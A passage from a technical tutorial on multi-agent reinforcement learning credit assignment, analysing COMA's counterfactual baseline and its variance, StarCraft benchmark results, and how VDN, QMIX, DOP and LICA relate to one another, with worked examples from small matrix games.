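2. The learner computes a target for the critic at every time step. The method, TD(λ), blends several forecasts of the return. Each one adds up the rewards actually received over the next few steps and uses an older copy of the critic to estimate the rest.
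3. Starting from the end of the episodes and working backwards, the learner takes one gradient step on the critic for each time step.
4. The learner runs the actor over the same episodes and computes every agent's credit with the updated critic. It multiplies each credit by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, adds up the results and updates the actor once.

The agents then play new episodes with the updated policies. COMA learns on-policy, so it does not keep a replay buffer of past episodes, unlike VDN and QMIX.

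### Why the baseline does not change the average update

The baseline can be much larger than the credit, but subtracting it does not bias learning. For a given state and given actions by the teammates, the baseline is the same number b whichever action agent i takes. Averaged over agent i's own random choice, its contribution to the update is

Σ π_i(a′ | h_i) ∇log π_i(a′ | h_i) × b = b × Σ ∇π_i(a′ | h_i) = b × ∇1 = 0

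The first step uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the network's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Since the contribution is zero for every state and every combination of teammates' actions, its average over them is also zero.

The same cancellation occurs in the game. Agent 1's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of playing B. When both actions are equally likely, increasing this parameter raises the log-probability of B at a rate of ½ and lowers that of A at the same rate. If agent 2 plays B, the baseline of 4.5 contributes −2.25 to the update when agent 1 plays B and +2.25 when it plays A. Because agent 1 is equally likely to play either action, these contributions average to zero.

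COMA also avoids the aristocrat utility's problem of a target that changes with the agent's policy. A COMA agent uses its credit only to set the size and sign of one policy update, not as a reward to accumulate, and the part of the credit that depends on the agent's own probabilities averages to zero in the update.

The proof requires only that the baseline not depend on the agent's own action, so it holds even if the critic is badly wrong. Once the baseline drops out, the remaining update uses Q(s, a) alone. Foerster and colleagues point out that this is the ordinary policy gradient for the whole team, treated as one agent whose policy is the product of the individual policies. They apply an existing convergence theorem for single-agent actor-critic methods. Under its conditions, which include a critic that learns faster than the policy, COMA approaches a locally optimal joint policy.

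So with an exact critic, COMA's credits change how noisy learning is but not its expected direction. In the table, for example, agent 1's average credit is −2 when it plays A and +2 when it plays B, whether the learner uses COMA's credits or the shared advantage.

COMA does not help a team when the actions needed for the best outcome score badly on average. Suppose each agent in Claus and Boutilier's game, with a penalty of 100, picks among its three actions at random. If both agents pick the same good action, they earn 10, and COMA credits each of them with +40. But the same action gets −70 when the partner picks the other good action, and about −0.7 when the partner plays safe. Its average credit is about −10, while the safe action averages about +20. A COMA team that starts at random will therefore, on average, move towards both agents playing safe, as independent learners do. COMA also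 misses contributions that appear only when several agents change their actions together, because it judges one agent at a time.

In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, if critics condition on the agents' histories, a centralised critic gives each agent the same expected gradient as a critic that sees only that agent's history and action. They conclude that centralising the critic cannot by itself fix the coordination failures of independent learners.

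### How much noise the baseline removes

In the example game, each play's update to agent 1's log-odds is the agent's credit times ½ if it played B, or times −½ if it played A. The average update is 1 for every kind of credit considered here, but the variance is about 3.1 with the raw team reward, 1.6 with the shared advantage and 0.6 with COMA.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, studied how such noise grows with the team. They compared an agent that learns from the joint value Q(s, a) with one that learns from a value for its own action only, which averages over what its teammates might do. The joint value adds variance of at most

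(n − 1) × (MG)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, M is the largest advantage that any agent's action can have given its teammates' actions, G is the largest size of the gradient of the agent's log-probability, and γ is the discount factor. With COMA's baseline, the limit becomes (M_i G)² / (1 − γ²), where M_i is the largest advantage of agent i alone, so the number of agents drops out. Both results are upper limits, and they assume exact critics and agents that see the full state.

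A counterfactual baseline does not remove all the noise. Kuba and colleagues split the variance of an update into parts due to the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action, and show that a baseline can reduce only the last part. In the example, COMA has removed all of that part. The remaining variance of 0.6 arises because B is worth 7 more than A when agent 2 plays B, but only 1 more when agent 2 plays A. If the agent knew its average advantages of −2 and +2, it would make the same update after every play, so the variance would be zero.

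On this measure a decentralised critic looks better than COMA's, and Lyu and colleagues prove that centralised critics add variance to the policy update. The case for a centralised critic is that it is easier to train, because the joint values in the example game stay fixed while each agent's own values shift with its partner's policy. COMA recalculates the average from the current policies. Lyu and colleagues tested both kinds of critic on a wide range of benchmarks and found no significant difference on most. Decentralised critics did better in tasks that favour stable policies.

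A different baseline would also make COMA's updates less noisy. COMA weights each action's value by the action's probability, whereas the optimal baseline gives additional weight to actions whose log-probability has a large gradient, which are usually the rare ones. Kuba and colleagues give the example of an agent with three actions, which have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, because the agent seldom takes the third action. The optimal baseline is about 43.7, and it lowers the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673.

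In their experiments, COMA earned higher rewards with the optimal baseline than with its own on easy StarCraft II maps. Adding the optimal baseline to multi-agent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy, raised its win rate from zero to 90% on one of the harder maps. They had left out PPO's usual advantage estimator to keep the comparison fair, so the zero does not represent PPO at its best. On a map with 27 agents, the optimal baseline cut the variance of the gradient's size by 40%.

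### The StarCraft experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles against the built-in AI of the original StarCraft. On the four maps, each side had three marines, five marines, five wraiths (flying units), or two dragoons and three zealots. Earlier researchers had mostly used one central controller that saw the whole battle and could order a unit to approach and attack in a single command. Foerster and colleagues gave each unit its own agent, limited its view to its firing range and removed the combined command. On the five-marine map, a hand-written rule that makes units advance and concentrate their fire won 98% of games with full vision but only 66% under these restrictions.

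At each time step, all agents received the same reward, which was the damage the team dealt minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. Foerster and colleagues ran 35 independent trials of each method, pausing training every 100 episodes to test the policies over 200 games.

"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" compares COMA with four reduced versions. In IAC-V and IAC-Q, each agent has its own critic, which sees only what the agent sees. The critic estimates a state value in IAC-V and a value for each action in IAC-Q. Central-V has a centralised critic that estimates only the state value. Central-QV learns both the joint action value and the state value and uses the difference as a shared advantage, so it differs from COMA mainly in the baseline. The table gives the average percentage of games won at the end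 of training, with 95% confidence intervals in the two columns used to test the baseline.

| Map | Hand-written rule | IAC-V | IAC-Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA | Best COMA agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 | 98 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 | 95 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 | 98 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 | 65 |

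COMA had the highest win rate of the learning methods on every map. It beat Central-QV by 4 to 10 percentage points, although their confidence intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths. On three of the four maps, Central-QV beat the better independent method by a larger margin than COMA beat Central-QV, at 27, 19 and 12 points. So on these maps the centralised critic contributed more than the counterfactual baseline. By the proof above, both baselines leave the expected update unchanged, so lower noise is the most likely reason for COMA's additional wins. Central-QV also learns two value functions instead of one, which could have affected the quality of its critic.

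On the mixed map, COMA teams won 47% of games on average, while the hand-written rule won 63%. Foerster and colleagues describe their best agents as competitive with earlier central controllers, but they compare the best of COMA's trained teams, not the average, with published results. Those controllers had full vision and the combined attack command, and they won 99% and 100% of games with five marines and 61% and 90% on the mixed map. Foerster and colleagues tuned COMA's settings on the five-marine map and reused them on the others.

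The largest team had five agents. When Foerster and colleagues tried other critic designs, they found that exploration limited larger teams more than critic size did. COMA was influential, but Amato notes that few researchers use it now because newer methods tend to outperform it.

### Errors in the critic and fading credit

COMA's credits depend on the critic's estimates for actions that the agent did not take, and the critic may have been trained on few examples of those actions. Suppose both agents in the example game play B only 5% of the time. They play (B,B) about once in 400 games, so the critic's estimate for it could easily be 0 instead of 8. After (A,B), agent 1 should receive −0.35 for playing A, but with this estimate it receives +0.05. After (B,B), agent 1 should receive +6.65 for the right choice, but it receives −0.95.

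COMA has some protection against this. The baseline weights each action by its probability, so an error on a rare action has little effect on the credit for a common one, and that effect averages out. The error is larger in the credit for the rare action itself. Updating the critic on each batch before computing credits helps here, because the critic's target includes the 8 that the team has just earned. COMA also maintains some exploration by spreading a share of probability evenly over all actions. This share falls from 50% to 2% during the first 750 training episodes, so with two actions, each keeps a probability of at least 1%. But this minimum applies to each agent's actions separately, and two agents at their minimums would choose a rare pair together once in 10,000 plays on average.

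The credit for an agent's usual action also shrinks as its policy becomes more certain. Suppose agent 2 always plays B while agent 1 plays A 99% of the time. Agent 1's baseline is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07, so A gets a credit of −0.07, even though the team scores 7 points less than it would if agent 1 played B. B gets a credit of +6.93, but agent 1 rarely plays it. The average update to agent 1's log-odds is about 25 times smaller than it would be if it chose A and B with equal probability.

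Foerster and colleagues count this as an advantage because small credits barely change a nearly settled policy, and they found training more stable than with Central-V. Any policy gradient with an exact critic has the same average update as COMA, so it slows down equally when an agent has nearly stopped exploring. The noise in COMA's updates falls along with its credits, but COMA does nothing extra to correct an agent that has settled on the wrong action.

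### Critics that see only the state

Foerster and colleagues gave the critic the true state of the game, while the agents acted on their histories. Amato calls this incorrect when agents see only part of the state. In his example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, so there are only two states, and the agents can either open a door or listen for noisy clues. A critic that receives only the state has to give the same value whether the agents have heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row or have heard nothing. Listening therefore appears to have no benefit, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

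The error comes from Q, which averages over all the histories that can lead to a state; the baseline still averages out. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the policy gradient can be arbitrarily large, and that COMA's convergence argument holds only if agents see the full state. Adding the agent's current observation to the critic's input, as Foerster and colleagues did, does not help, because the state already contains everything in the observation. The critic would need the history of the agents' observations and actions.

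Lyu and colleagues and Amato recommend giving the critic both the state and the joint history. Such a critic is unbiased, because averaging its values over the states that are possible given a history yields the correct value of that history. It adds some variance to the policy update, but Lyu and colleagues found that it usually performed better in practice. COMA's formula stays the same except that Q(h, s, a) replaces Q(s, a).

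The objection matters most in tasks where agents have to gather information. Amato accepts that state-only critics can work well when agents see nearly everything, citing the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as an example. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that tasks with little hidden information are not sensitive to the bias. They add that many popular benchmarks are of this kind, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a state-only critic will work well in other tasks.

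### Continuous actions

COMA's baseline sums over an agent's possible actions, which can't be listed when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. Foerster and colleagues suggested either averaging the critic's values over a random sample of actions or choosing forms of policy and critic for which the average has an exact formula, but they tested neither.

Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, argues that random sampling works badly because the critic may have had little training on the sampled actions. The proposed method, SAFE, uses a default action, as the difference reward does, but draws it from the agent's own replay buffer at each training step. The learner then subtracts the critic's value for that action, with the teammates' actions fixed. The critic has trained on such actions, nobody has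 to choose a default by hand, and the default shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. In a driving simulation, the defaults of two vehicles moved from nearly straight ahead to a left turn as they learned to steer around obstacles.

Huang tested SAFE with two to seven vehicles that had to keep close together while avoiding oncoming traffic. With three vehicles and two obstacles, SAFE's collision rate was 6.7%, against 75.9% for QMIX and 99.3% for COMA. The comparison favours SAFE because the other methods could choose only from five coarse commands, such as changing lane or speeding up, in a task that needs fine steering. Huang therefore also compared SAFE with methods that steer continuously, including COMA with a sampled baseline and a centralised critic with no baseline, and it clearly outperformed them all. These tests used a single traffic scenario, and every experiment had three runs.

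Huang's explanation for the result is less convincing than the result. Huang argues that a sampled baseline biases the policy gradient and that SAFE's does not, but an action freshly sampled from the policy is just as independent of the action the agent took as one drawn from the replay buffer, so the proof above covers both. A more plausible difference is that the critic is more accurate on actions from the buffer. Even this is hard to reconcile with the deterministic policy gradient, the update that Huang's theory covers. That update follows the slope of the critic with respect to the agent's own action. A baseline that does not contain that action has zero slope with respect to it, so it should drop out of every update as well as the average. If so, SAFE's lead over a centralised critic with no baseline must come from some other difference between the two training procedures.

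## How different are implicit and explicit credit?

Researchers agree that VDN and QMIX are implicit methods and that COMA is an explicit one. They disagree about many later methods because they use different tests to tell the two families apart. The families are also more similar mathematically than their names suggest, since under some conditions VDN's utilities contain the same credits that COMA computes, averaged over teammates' actions.

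### Three tests for the same two labels

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020) defined both terms in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show where their own method, LICA, fits. They describe explicit methods as those that provide a strategy for attributing contributions to agents, with a guarantee of at least local optimality, and implicit methods as those that do not deliberately assess individual actions against a baseline. COMA is explicit because it compares each action with a counterfactual baseline, and VDN is implicit because it only fits a team value. Because they define implicit methods only by what those methods lack, the term also covers methods that make no attempt to assign credit, such as independent learning.

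*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) instead separates the two by the order of training. An implicit method trains the central critic and the agents as a whole. An explicit method updates the critic first, uses it to compute a reward or value for each agent, and then trains the agents on the result. LICA fits neither description fully. It updates its critic and its policies with separate losses, as COMA does, but it never computes a reward or value for an individual agent. Li and colleagues list it as implicit, so they seem to give more weight to the computed credit than to the separate training.

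Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the division from Zhou and colleagues but define it by what each agent receives. An explicit method gives each agent a measure of its own action's contribution and scales the agent's update accordingly. An implicit method relies on a learned function that links the agents' policies to the joint action value. Chen and colleagues don't apply this definition consistently. Their introduction cites VDAC as explicit, but their review of earlier work lists it as implicit. They also call their own method, MAPPG, explicit, although it multiplies every agent's update by the same number, an exponential function of the joint action value. The exponential makes the best joint action stand out but doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's.

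The 2026 paper *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* uses "explicit" in another sense. The environment already reports a separate reward for each agent, and the team's goal is to maximize the sum. The method records which agents can influence which others' next states. When it updates one agent, it counts a teammate's rewards only from the first step at which the agent's action could have affected that teammate, because earlier rewards would only add noise. If every agent can affect every other immediately, the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient on the summed reward. It can't help when the environment reports only a team score.

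### Methods between the two families

Methods differ in whether they build the team value from per-agent values and in what signal each agent learns from. These two properties combine in many ways, so they describe a method better than the single label "implicit" or "explicit" does.

| Method | Team value built from per-agent values? | Signal each agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Yes | The team error, passed back through the mixing network |
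| VDAC with nonlinear mixing | Yes | One team advantage, the same for every agent |
| DOP | Yes | The agent's own advantage times a weight |
| COMA | No | The team value minus a counterfactual baseline |
| QPD | No | The agent's share of the critic's value |
| MADDPG | No | The slope of the team value with respect to the agent's action |
| LICA | No | The slope of the team value with respect to the agent's action probabilities |
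| MAPPO | No | One team advantage, the same for every agent |

Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG in 2017, mainly for continuous actions. Each agent's policy outputs a single action, and the learner moves that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate while the teammates' actions stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues don't label MADDPG as implicit or explicit, while Chen and colleagues call it implicit. In *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020), Wang, Han and colleagues say that MADDPG leaves credit assignment "largely untouched".

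That judgement seems too harsh, because MADDPG does send different signals to different agents. Suppose each agent in the two-agent game picks a number between 0 (for A) and 1 (for B), and the team earns x + y + 6xy. This formula gives the game's payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8 when both agents pick 0 or 1. If agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, the slope of the reward with respect to each agent's own action is 7 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Switching agent 1 to B would gain 7, and switching agent 2 to A would lose 1, so the slopes match the difference rewards in size. The match is exact because this reward is linear in each agent's own action. With a curved reward, the slope would describe only the effect of small changes.

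QPD, which Li and colleagues call explicit, also uses the critic's gradients. It sums them along a path, a technique called integrated gradients, and gives each agent its part of the total as credit. MADDPG and QPD therefore get their information from the same gradients, but QPD turns it into a number for each agent before training the agents, while MADDPG passes it straight into the policies.

VDAC, which Chen and colleagues classify as both implicit and explicit, is a value-decomposition actor-critic. It combines per-agent values into a team value by adding them or using a monotonic mixing network like QMIX's. According to Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, it trains the policies with a temporal-difference advantage, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Wang, Deng and Ren (2025),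 in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, classify such methods by their gradients instead of as implicit or explicit. They point out that with nonlinear mixing, every agent's update depends on the joint value, so one agent's mistake can push teammates away from correct actions. The per-agent values shape the critic without giving each policy its own credit.

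MAPPO, the usual name for multi-agent PPO, fits neither the implicit nor the explicit family. In its basic form, a central critic estimates the value of the state, and every agent receives the same advantage. Learning which agents helped therefore takes many plays, as with any shared advantage.

### Two other choices that come with the labels

VDN and QMIX are value-based and off-policy, while COMA trains policies directly and on-policy. QMIX and COMA therefore differ in three ways, including how they assign credit, and their scores alone cannot show which difference mattered. Wong and colleagues' survey sorts methods into value-based and policy-based, which also separates VDN and QMIX from COMA. The survey groups VDAC with the value-based methods, although VDAC trains policies.

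A designer can make these choices independently. LICA is implicit but trains policies on fresh experience, while MADDPG trains policies from a replay buffer. Li and colleagues' method is explicit, but like QMIX, it uses Q-network agents that explore epsilon-greedily.

Zhou and colleagues explain how this affected tests on SMAC, the StarCraft II benchmark. Its creators had reduced the batch size and number of updates for on-policy methods so that they would use about as much experience as methods with a replay buffer. A poor score for COMA could then come from its credit formula or from training on small, noisy batches. Zhou and colleagues instead gave every method batches of 32 episodes and the same number of updates, with 32 million steps on easy maps and 64 million on harder ones. This is fairer to on-policy methods, but the benefit of reusing experience is harder to see when so much is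 available.

### Does a team need a credit formula?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a team does not need explicit credit assignment if the central critic's gradients carry enough information for the agents to maximise the joint action value and the agents keep exploring throughout training.

To meet the first condition, LICA uses a hypernetwork, as QMIX does, but its state-dependent weights multiply the agents' action probabilities instead of their utilities. A plain critic receives the state and actions concatenated, so its first layer only adds their effects. Because LICA multiplies them, the state directly enters the gradient that each policy follows. The weights can have any sign because LICA's agents act on their own policies and do not need utilities that satisfy IGM.

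In the two-agent game, let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play B, and suppose the critic has learned the expected reward, p + q + 6pq. The critic's slope with respect to p is then 1 + 6q, which is 4 when agent 2 tosses a coin. COMA's average credits for agent 1 are −2 for A and +2 for B, which also differ by 4. LICA needs no separate formula because the chain rule gives the same comparison, averaged over agent 2's choices.

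This works only if the critic is accurate for probabilities as well as for actions. LICA trains its critic on the actions the agents took, which correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1, and then differentiates it at values in between. A network could fit all four payoffs perfectly and still have the wrong slope at one half. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency but report that the policies often learned faster this way than with sampled actions. Their first condition also nearly assumes the conclusion. If following the critic's gradient already leads each agent to help the team, little of the credit problem remains except whether training can produce such a critic.

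Zhou and colleagues designed a small game to show that COMA's formula is a handicap. Two cars arrive at a junction, and each either passes or waits. The team earns 1 if exactly one car passes and 0 otherwise, so two of the four joint actions are optimal. Zhou and colleagues argue that COMA's credits average zero over the four joint actions, and that with an exact critic, COMA agents would on average do no better than random ones.

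The calculation is right when both cars pass with probability one half, but the zero gradient is not specific to COMA. If the cars pass with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p + q − 2pq, and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. This is zero at q = ½, so an accurate LICA critic would give the first car no gradient either. At any other value of q, the gradient is nonzero under both methods. If the second car passes 60% of the time, the slope is −0.2, so the first car learns to wait, which makes passing better for the second car.

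Zhou and colleagues trained both methods from 20,000 random starting points for 60 steps each, and LICA's agents quickly settled on one of the two good outcomes. The researchers add that COMA's agents can also get there in practice because of imperfect critics and random sampling. Random starting points almost never fall exactly on the balance point, so the test mainly measures how quickly each method moves away from it. LICA may well be faster because it uses the teammates' probabilities, which avoids the noise of their sampled actions.

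The StarCraft experiments give the first condition better support. On a SMAC map with five marines against six, Zhou and colleagues replaced LICA's critic with a plain one and got poor results, even when they matched the level of exploration. This shows that the form of the critic matters to LICA. Testing whether a credit formula would add anything would require training COMA with the same critic and exploration rule.

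For the second condition, LICA changes the usual entropy bonus, which rewards policies for staying random. It divides the gradient of the bonus by the policy's current entropy, so the push towards randomness grows as the policy becomes more certain. For example, a policy that gives one action a probability of 97% and three others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17, while one that gives all four equal probability has an entropy of 1.39. The division multiplies the gradient by about eight times as much for the first policy as for the second. On the same map, this kept exploration steady throughout training. An ordinary bonus of the right size reached a similar win rate, but small changes in its size could lead to very different amounts of exploration.

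Continued exploration can also hurt the team. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the gradient of an accurate critic points toward the safe action as long as partners act at random, whether or not the method has a credit formula.

### COMA's formula with an additive critic

DOP, the method of Wang, Han and colleagues, combines the two families. It is an actor-critic method like COMA, but its critic is a weighted sum of per-agent values:

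Q_tot = k_1 Q_1(a_1) + … + k_n Q_n(a_n) + b

The nonnegative weights k_i and the constant b come from networks that receive all the agents' histories but not their current actions. The learner trains this critic on the team reward alone.

With such a critic, every teammate's term is the same in the team value and in COMA's counterfactual baseline, and so is b. They cancel when COMA subtracts the baseline, leaving

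A_i = k_i × [Q_i(a_i) − Σ π_i(x) Q_i(x)]

where the sum runs over agent i's actions x. The credit is the agent's own advantage times its weight, and it no longer depends on what the teammates did. Wang, Han and colleagues derive DOP's policy update this way from the aristocrat utility, so DOP uses an explicit formula. They also write that learning the critic "implicitly" assigns credit, and *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) repeats that description. Both descriptions are accurate, because the formula reads off a division that the critic's training has already made.

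When both agents in the two-agent game choose their actions by coin toss, the best additive fit with weights of 1 gives agent 1 a credit of −2 for A and +2 for B, whatever agent 2 does. This additive critic predicts every payoff incorrectly, but the policy update it produces is correct on average and the same after every play. COMA's update varies with agent 2's action.

Wang, Han and colleagues prove a more general result. Their simplifying assumptions include tables in place of neural networks and a critic that has fully fitted the current policies' values. Under these assumptions, each Q_i ranks agent i's actions in the same order as their true average returns, so a small enough policy update never lowers the team's expected return, even though the critic's estimates are wrong.

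The cancellation requires a linear critic. In the QMIX network that fits the example payoffs exactly, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1. After (A,B), applying COMA's formula to the network's output gives agent 1 a credit of −3.5, while multiplying agent 1's own advantage, −0.5, by the mixing network's slope gives −1.1. After (B,B), the two results are 3.5 and 7.9.

Linearity also makes it practical to reuse old experience. To learn about the current policies from old data, DOP's critic needs the expected value of the next step over all joint actions. On one StarCraft map with ten agents and up to 20 actions each, a joint critic would have to sum about ten trillion terms. A weighted sum needs only 200, because the critic can average each agent's values separately. Wang, Han and colleagues also tried estimating the average from 200 sampled joint actions, but with larger teams this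 did worse than not reusing old experience.

An on-policy version of DOP, which differs from COMA only in the form of its critic, learned better and more stably than COMA on SMAC. On one map, COMA's policies deteriorated after two million steps, while on-policy DOP kept its performance. Versions of DOP that also reused old experience did much better still. The critic's form and the reuse of experience therefore both improved learning. The credit formula cannot explain COMA's poorer results in these tests, since DOP uses the same one.

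### VDN's utilities contain COMA's average credit

The second link needs no policy gradient. In symbols, the formula of Wang, Ren and colleagues for VDN's utilities is

Q_i(a_i) = E[y | a_i] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y] + w_i

Here y is the training target, E[y | a_i] is its average over the data in which agent i played a_i, E[y] is its overall average, and w_i is the arbitrary constant. Since the level of a utility is arbitrary, a fair comparison with COMA uses the utility minus its average over the agent's own policy. If the data comes from the current policies, that average is E[y]/n + w_i. Subtracting it removes the constant and leaves

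E[y | a_i] − E[y]

In a one-step game, the target y is just the reward. COMA's credit for agent i's action is the reward minus its average over agent i's actions, with the teammates' actions fixed. Averaging this credit over the teammates' actions gives E[y | a_i] − E[y], which is VDN's credit for the same action.

In the example, agent 1's utility for A is −0.75 and its average utility is 1.25, so its VDN credit for A is −2.0. COMA's credit for A is −0.5 if agent 2 plays A and −3.5 if agent 2 plays B, which also averages −2.0. The match does not depend on coin tosses. If agent 2 plays B 90% of the time and agent 1 still tosses a coin, VDN's credit for A is 0.9 − 4.1 = −3.2, and COMA's average is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × (−3.5) = −3.2.

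The raw utilities differ from COMA's credits in one way. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 8 for every joint action. COMA gives both agents a credit of 0, because their actions don't change the reward. VDN's formula gives each agent a utility of 4, because the utilities must add up to the team's value. Wang, Ren and colleagues note that such a constant makes no difference to a policy gradient, but Q-learning needs it to estimate values correctly.

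The equality relies on several conditions, each of which can fail in practice. One is that the data comes from the current policies. Suppose the second car in the junction game used to pass 80% of the time and now passes 20%. For the first car, passing is worth 1 − 2q more than waiting, where q is the probability that the second car passes, so the gap has changed from −0.6 to +0.6. VDN trained on the old data would rate waiting higher for the first car, while COMA with an accurate critic would on average rate passing higher.

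The agents must also have tried every action, and their choices must be independent in the training data. A replay buffer can violate independence even if the agents always act separately. Suppose a team played (A,A) early in training and (B,B) later, and its buffer holds equal amounts of both. VDN then fits the data perfectly whenever the agents' utilities for A add up to 0 and their utilities for B add up to 8, so agent 1 could get all the credit for the improvement or none of it. COMA's critic could also be inaccurate on this data, because it would have to extrapolate the value of (A,B), which the team never played.

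If the agents can't infer the state from their own observations, the hidden state makes those observations correlated, and one agent's utility can include effects of a teammate's actions. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that a general formula for these utilities that works when agents can't infer the state, or when they don't choose actions independently, would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems with no known closed-form solution.

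Longer tasks also break the equality because the two methods use different targets. VDN's target is based on the team's best next action according to VDN's own estimates, while COMA's critic evaluates the current policies. In the two-step game, suppose both agents play B with probability p in the state with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8. COMA values that state at 2p + 6p², which exceeds the guaranteed 7 only when p is above about 93%. VDN's estimate, as noted earlier, passes 7 from about 60%, so VDN would start steering agent 1 towards the better state much earlier. This difference comes from using value-based rather than policy-based learning, and a value-based method with an explicit credit formula could make this shift equally early.

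## When do limits on the value function spoil coordination?

VDN's utilities and COMA's credits agree on average, so both can fail in a game where averages are misleading. A team can fail because its method's value function cannot represent the payoffs or because training does not lead the agents to the right values, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

### Payoffs that a monotonic mixer cannot fit

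A monotonic mixing network can fit payoffs exactly only if each agent has one ranking of its actions that holds whatever its teammates do. Researchers call payoffs that violate this condition non-monotonic. The payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 meet the condition because B is always better than A. Rashid and colleagues violate it by raising the reward for (A,A) from 0 to 2. Agent 1 should now play A if agent 2 plays A (a reward of 2 instead of 1) and B if agent 2 plays B (8 instead of 1). But QMIX has to rank one of agent 1's actions above the other, and switching to the higher-ranked action can never lower Q_tot.

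The table shows the fits with the least squared error when both agents choose by coin toss.

| Joint action | True reward | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) | Best additive fit (VDN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | 1 | 1.33 | 3 |
| (B,B) | 8 | 8 | 6 |

QMIX's fit is wrong for three of the four joint actions, but both agents still prefer B, and the value of (B,B) is exactly right. In a longer task, the training targets use only this highest value, so QMIX would also pass the correct value back to earlier steps. VDN also chooses (B,B) but undervalues it. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) proves that an exact monotonic fit always gets the best reward right if it ranks the best joint action first. If it ranks another joint action first, it can value the best one far below its true reward.

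These payoffs do satisfy IGM, since (B,B) is the only best joint action and both agents can give B their highest utility. Any game with a single best joint action satisfies IGM for the same reason, so QMIX's restriction is stronger than decentralised action requires. Hidden information can also prevent QMIX from representing the true values, even if the payoffs in each state are monotonic, because an agent may need opposite rankings of its actions in two states it cannot tell apart.

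### A game that teaches agents to avoid the best action

Son and colleagues designed a game in which the fit goes wrong and takes the choice of action with it.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents should play A. But against a partner who picks at random, A earns −5.3 on average, while B and C each earn −4. Agents that judge their actions by these averages learn to avoid A, and the less often one agent plays A, the worse A becomes for the other. This is called relative overgeneralisation. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as agents undervaluing the best joint actions and favouring worse ones. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has the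 same structure.

Son and colleagues found that VDN and QMIX both learned to play a joint action with a reward of 0 instead of (A,A). In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX on a version of the game where (A,A) has a reward of 12, with agents that mostly took the actions they rated highest. QMIX estimated the value of (A,A) as −12.

In the Weighted QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues use Son's game to argue that QMIX fails even when it knows every payoff and fits all nine joint actions with equal weight. They say the best monotonic fit assigns −12 to every joint action that includes A and 0 to the rest, but other monotonic fits have a lower error.

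| Joint actions | True reward | Best additive fit | Fit in the Weighted QMIX paper | Best monotonic fit with A ranked last | Best monotonic fit with A ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.2 | −12 | −8 | 8 |
| One plays A | −12 | −4.9 | −12 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total squared error** | 0 | 455 | 400 | 320 | 288 |

An exact monotonic fit would therefore choose (A,A), but by a small margin. If each agent played A in less than about 32% of the data, instead of a third, ranking A last would fit better. Adding a third safe action would also make ranking A last fit better, with an error of 343, compared with 518 for ranking it first. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives a reward of 3 for (B,B) and 5 for (C,C).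 In that variant, the best fit that ranks A first has an error of 410, while one that ranks it last has an error of 326. The general argument in the Weighted QMIX paper therefore holds, although its example does not support it.

QMIX probably fails in Son's game because of the path training takes, since the monotonic restriction alone does not explain the failure. Action A does worse on average, so its utility falls early. Gradient descent then settles into the best fit among those that rank A last, where small changes no longer reduce the error. With less exploration, the agents rarely play (A,A), which makes this ranking harder to undo.

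### A perfect critic does not remove the problem

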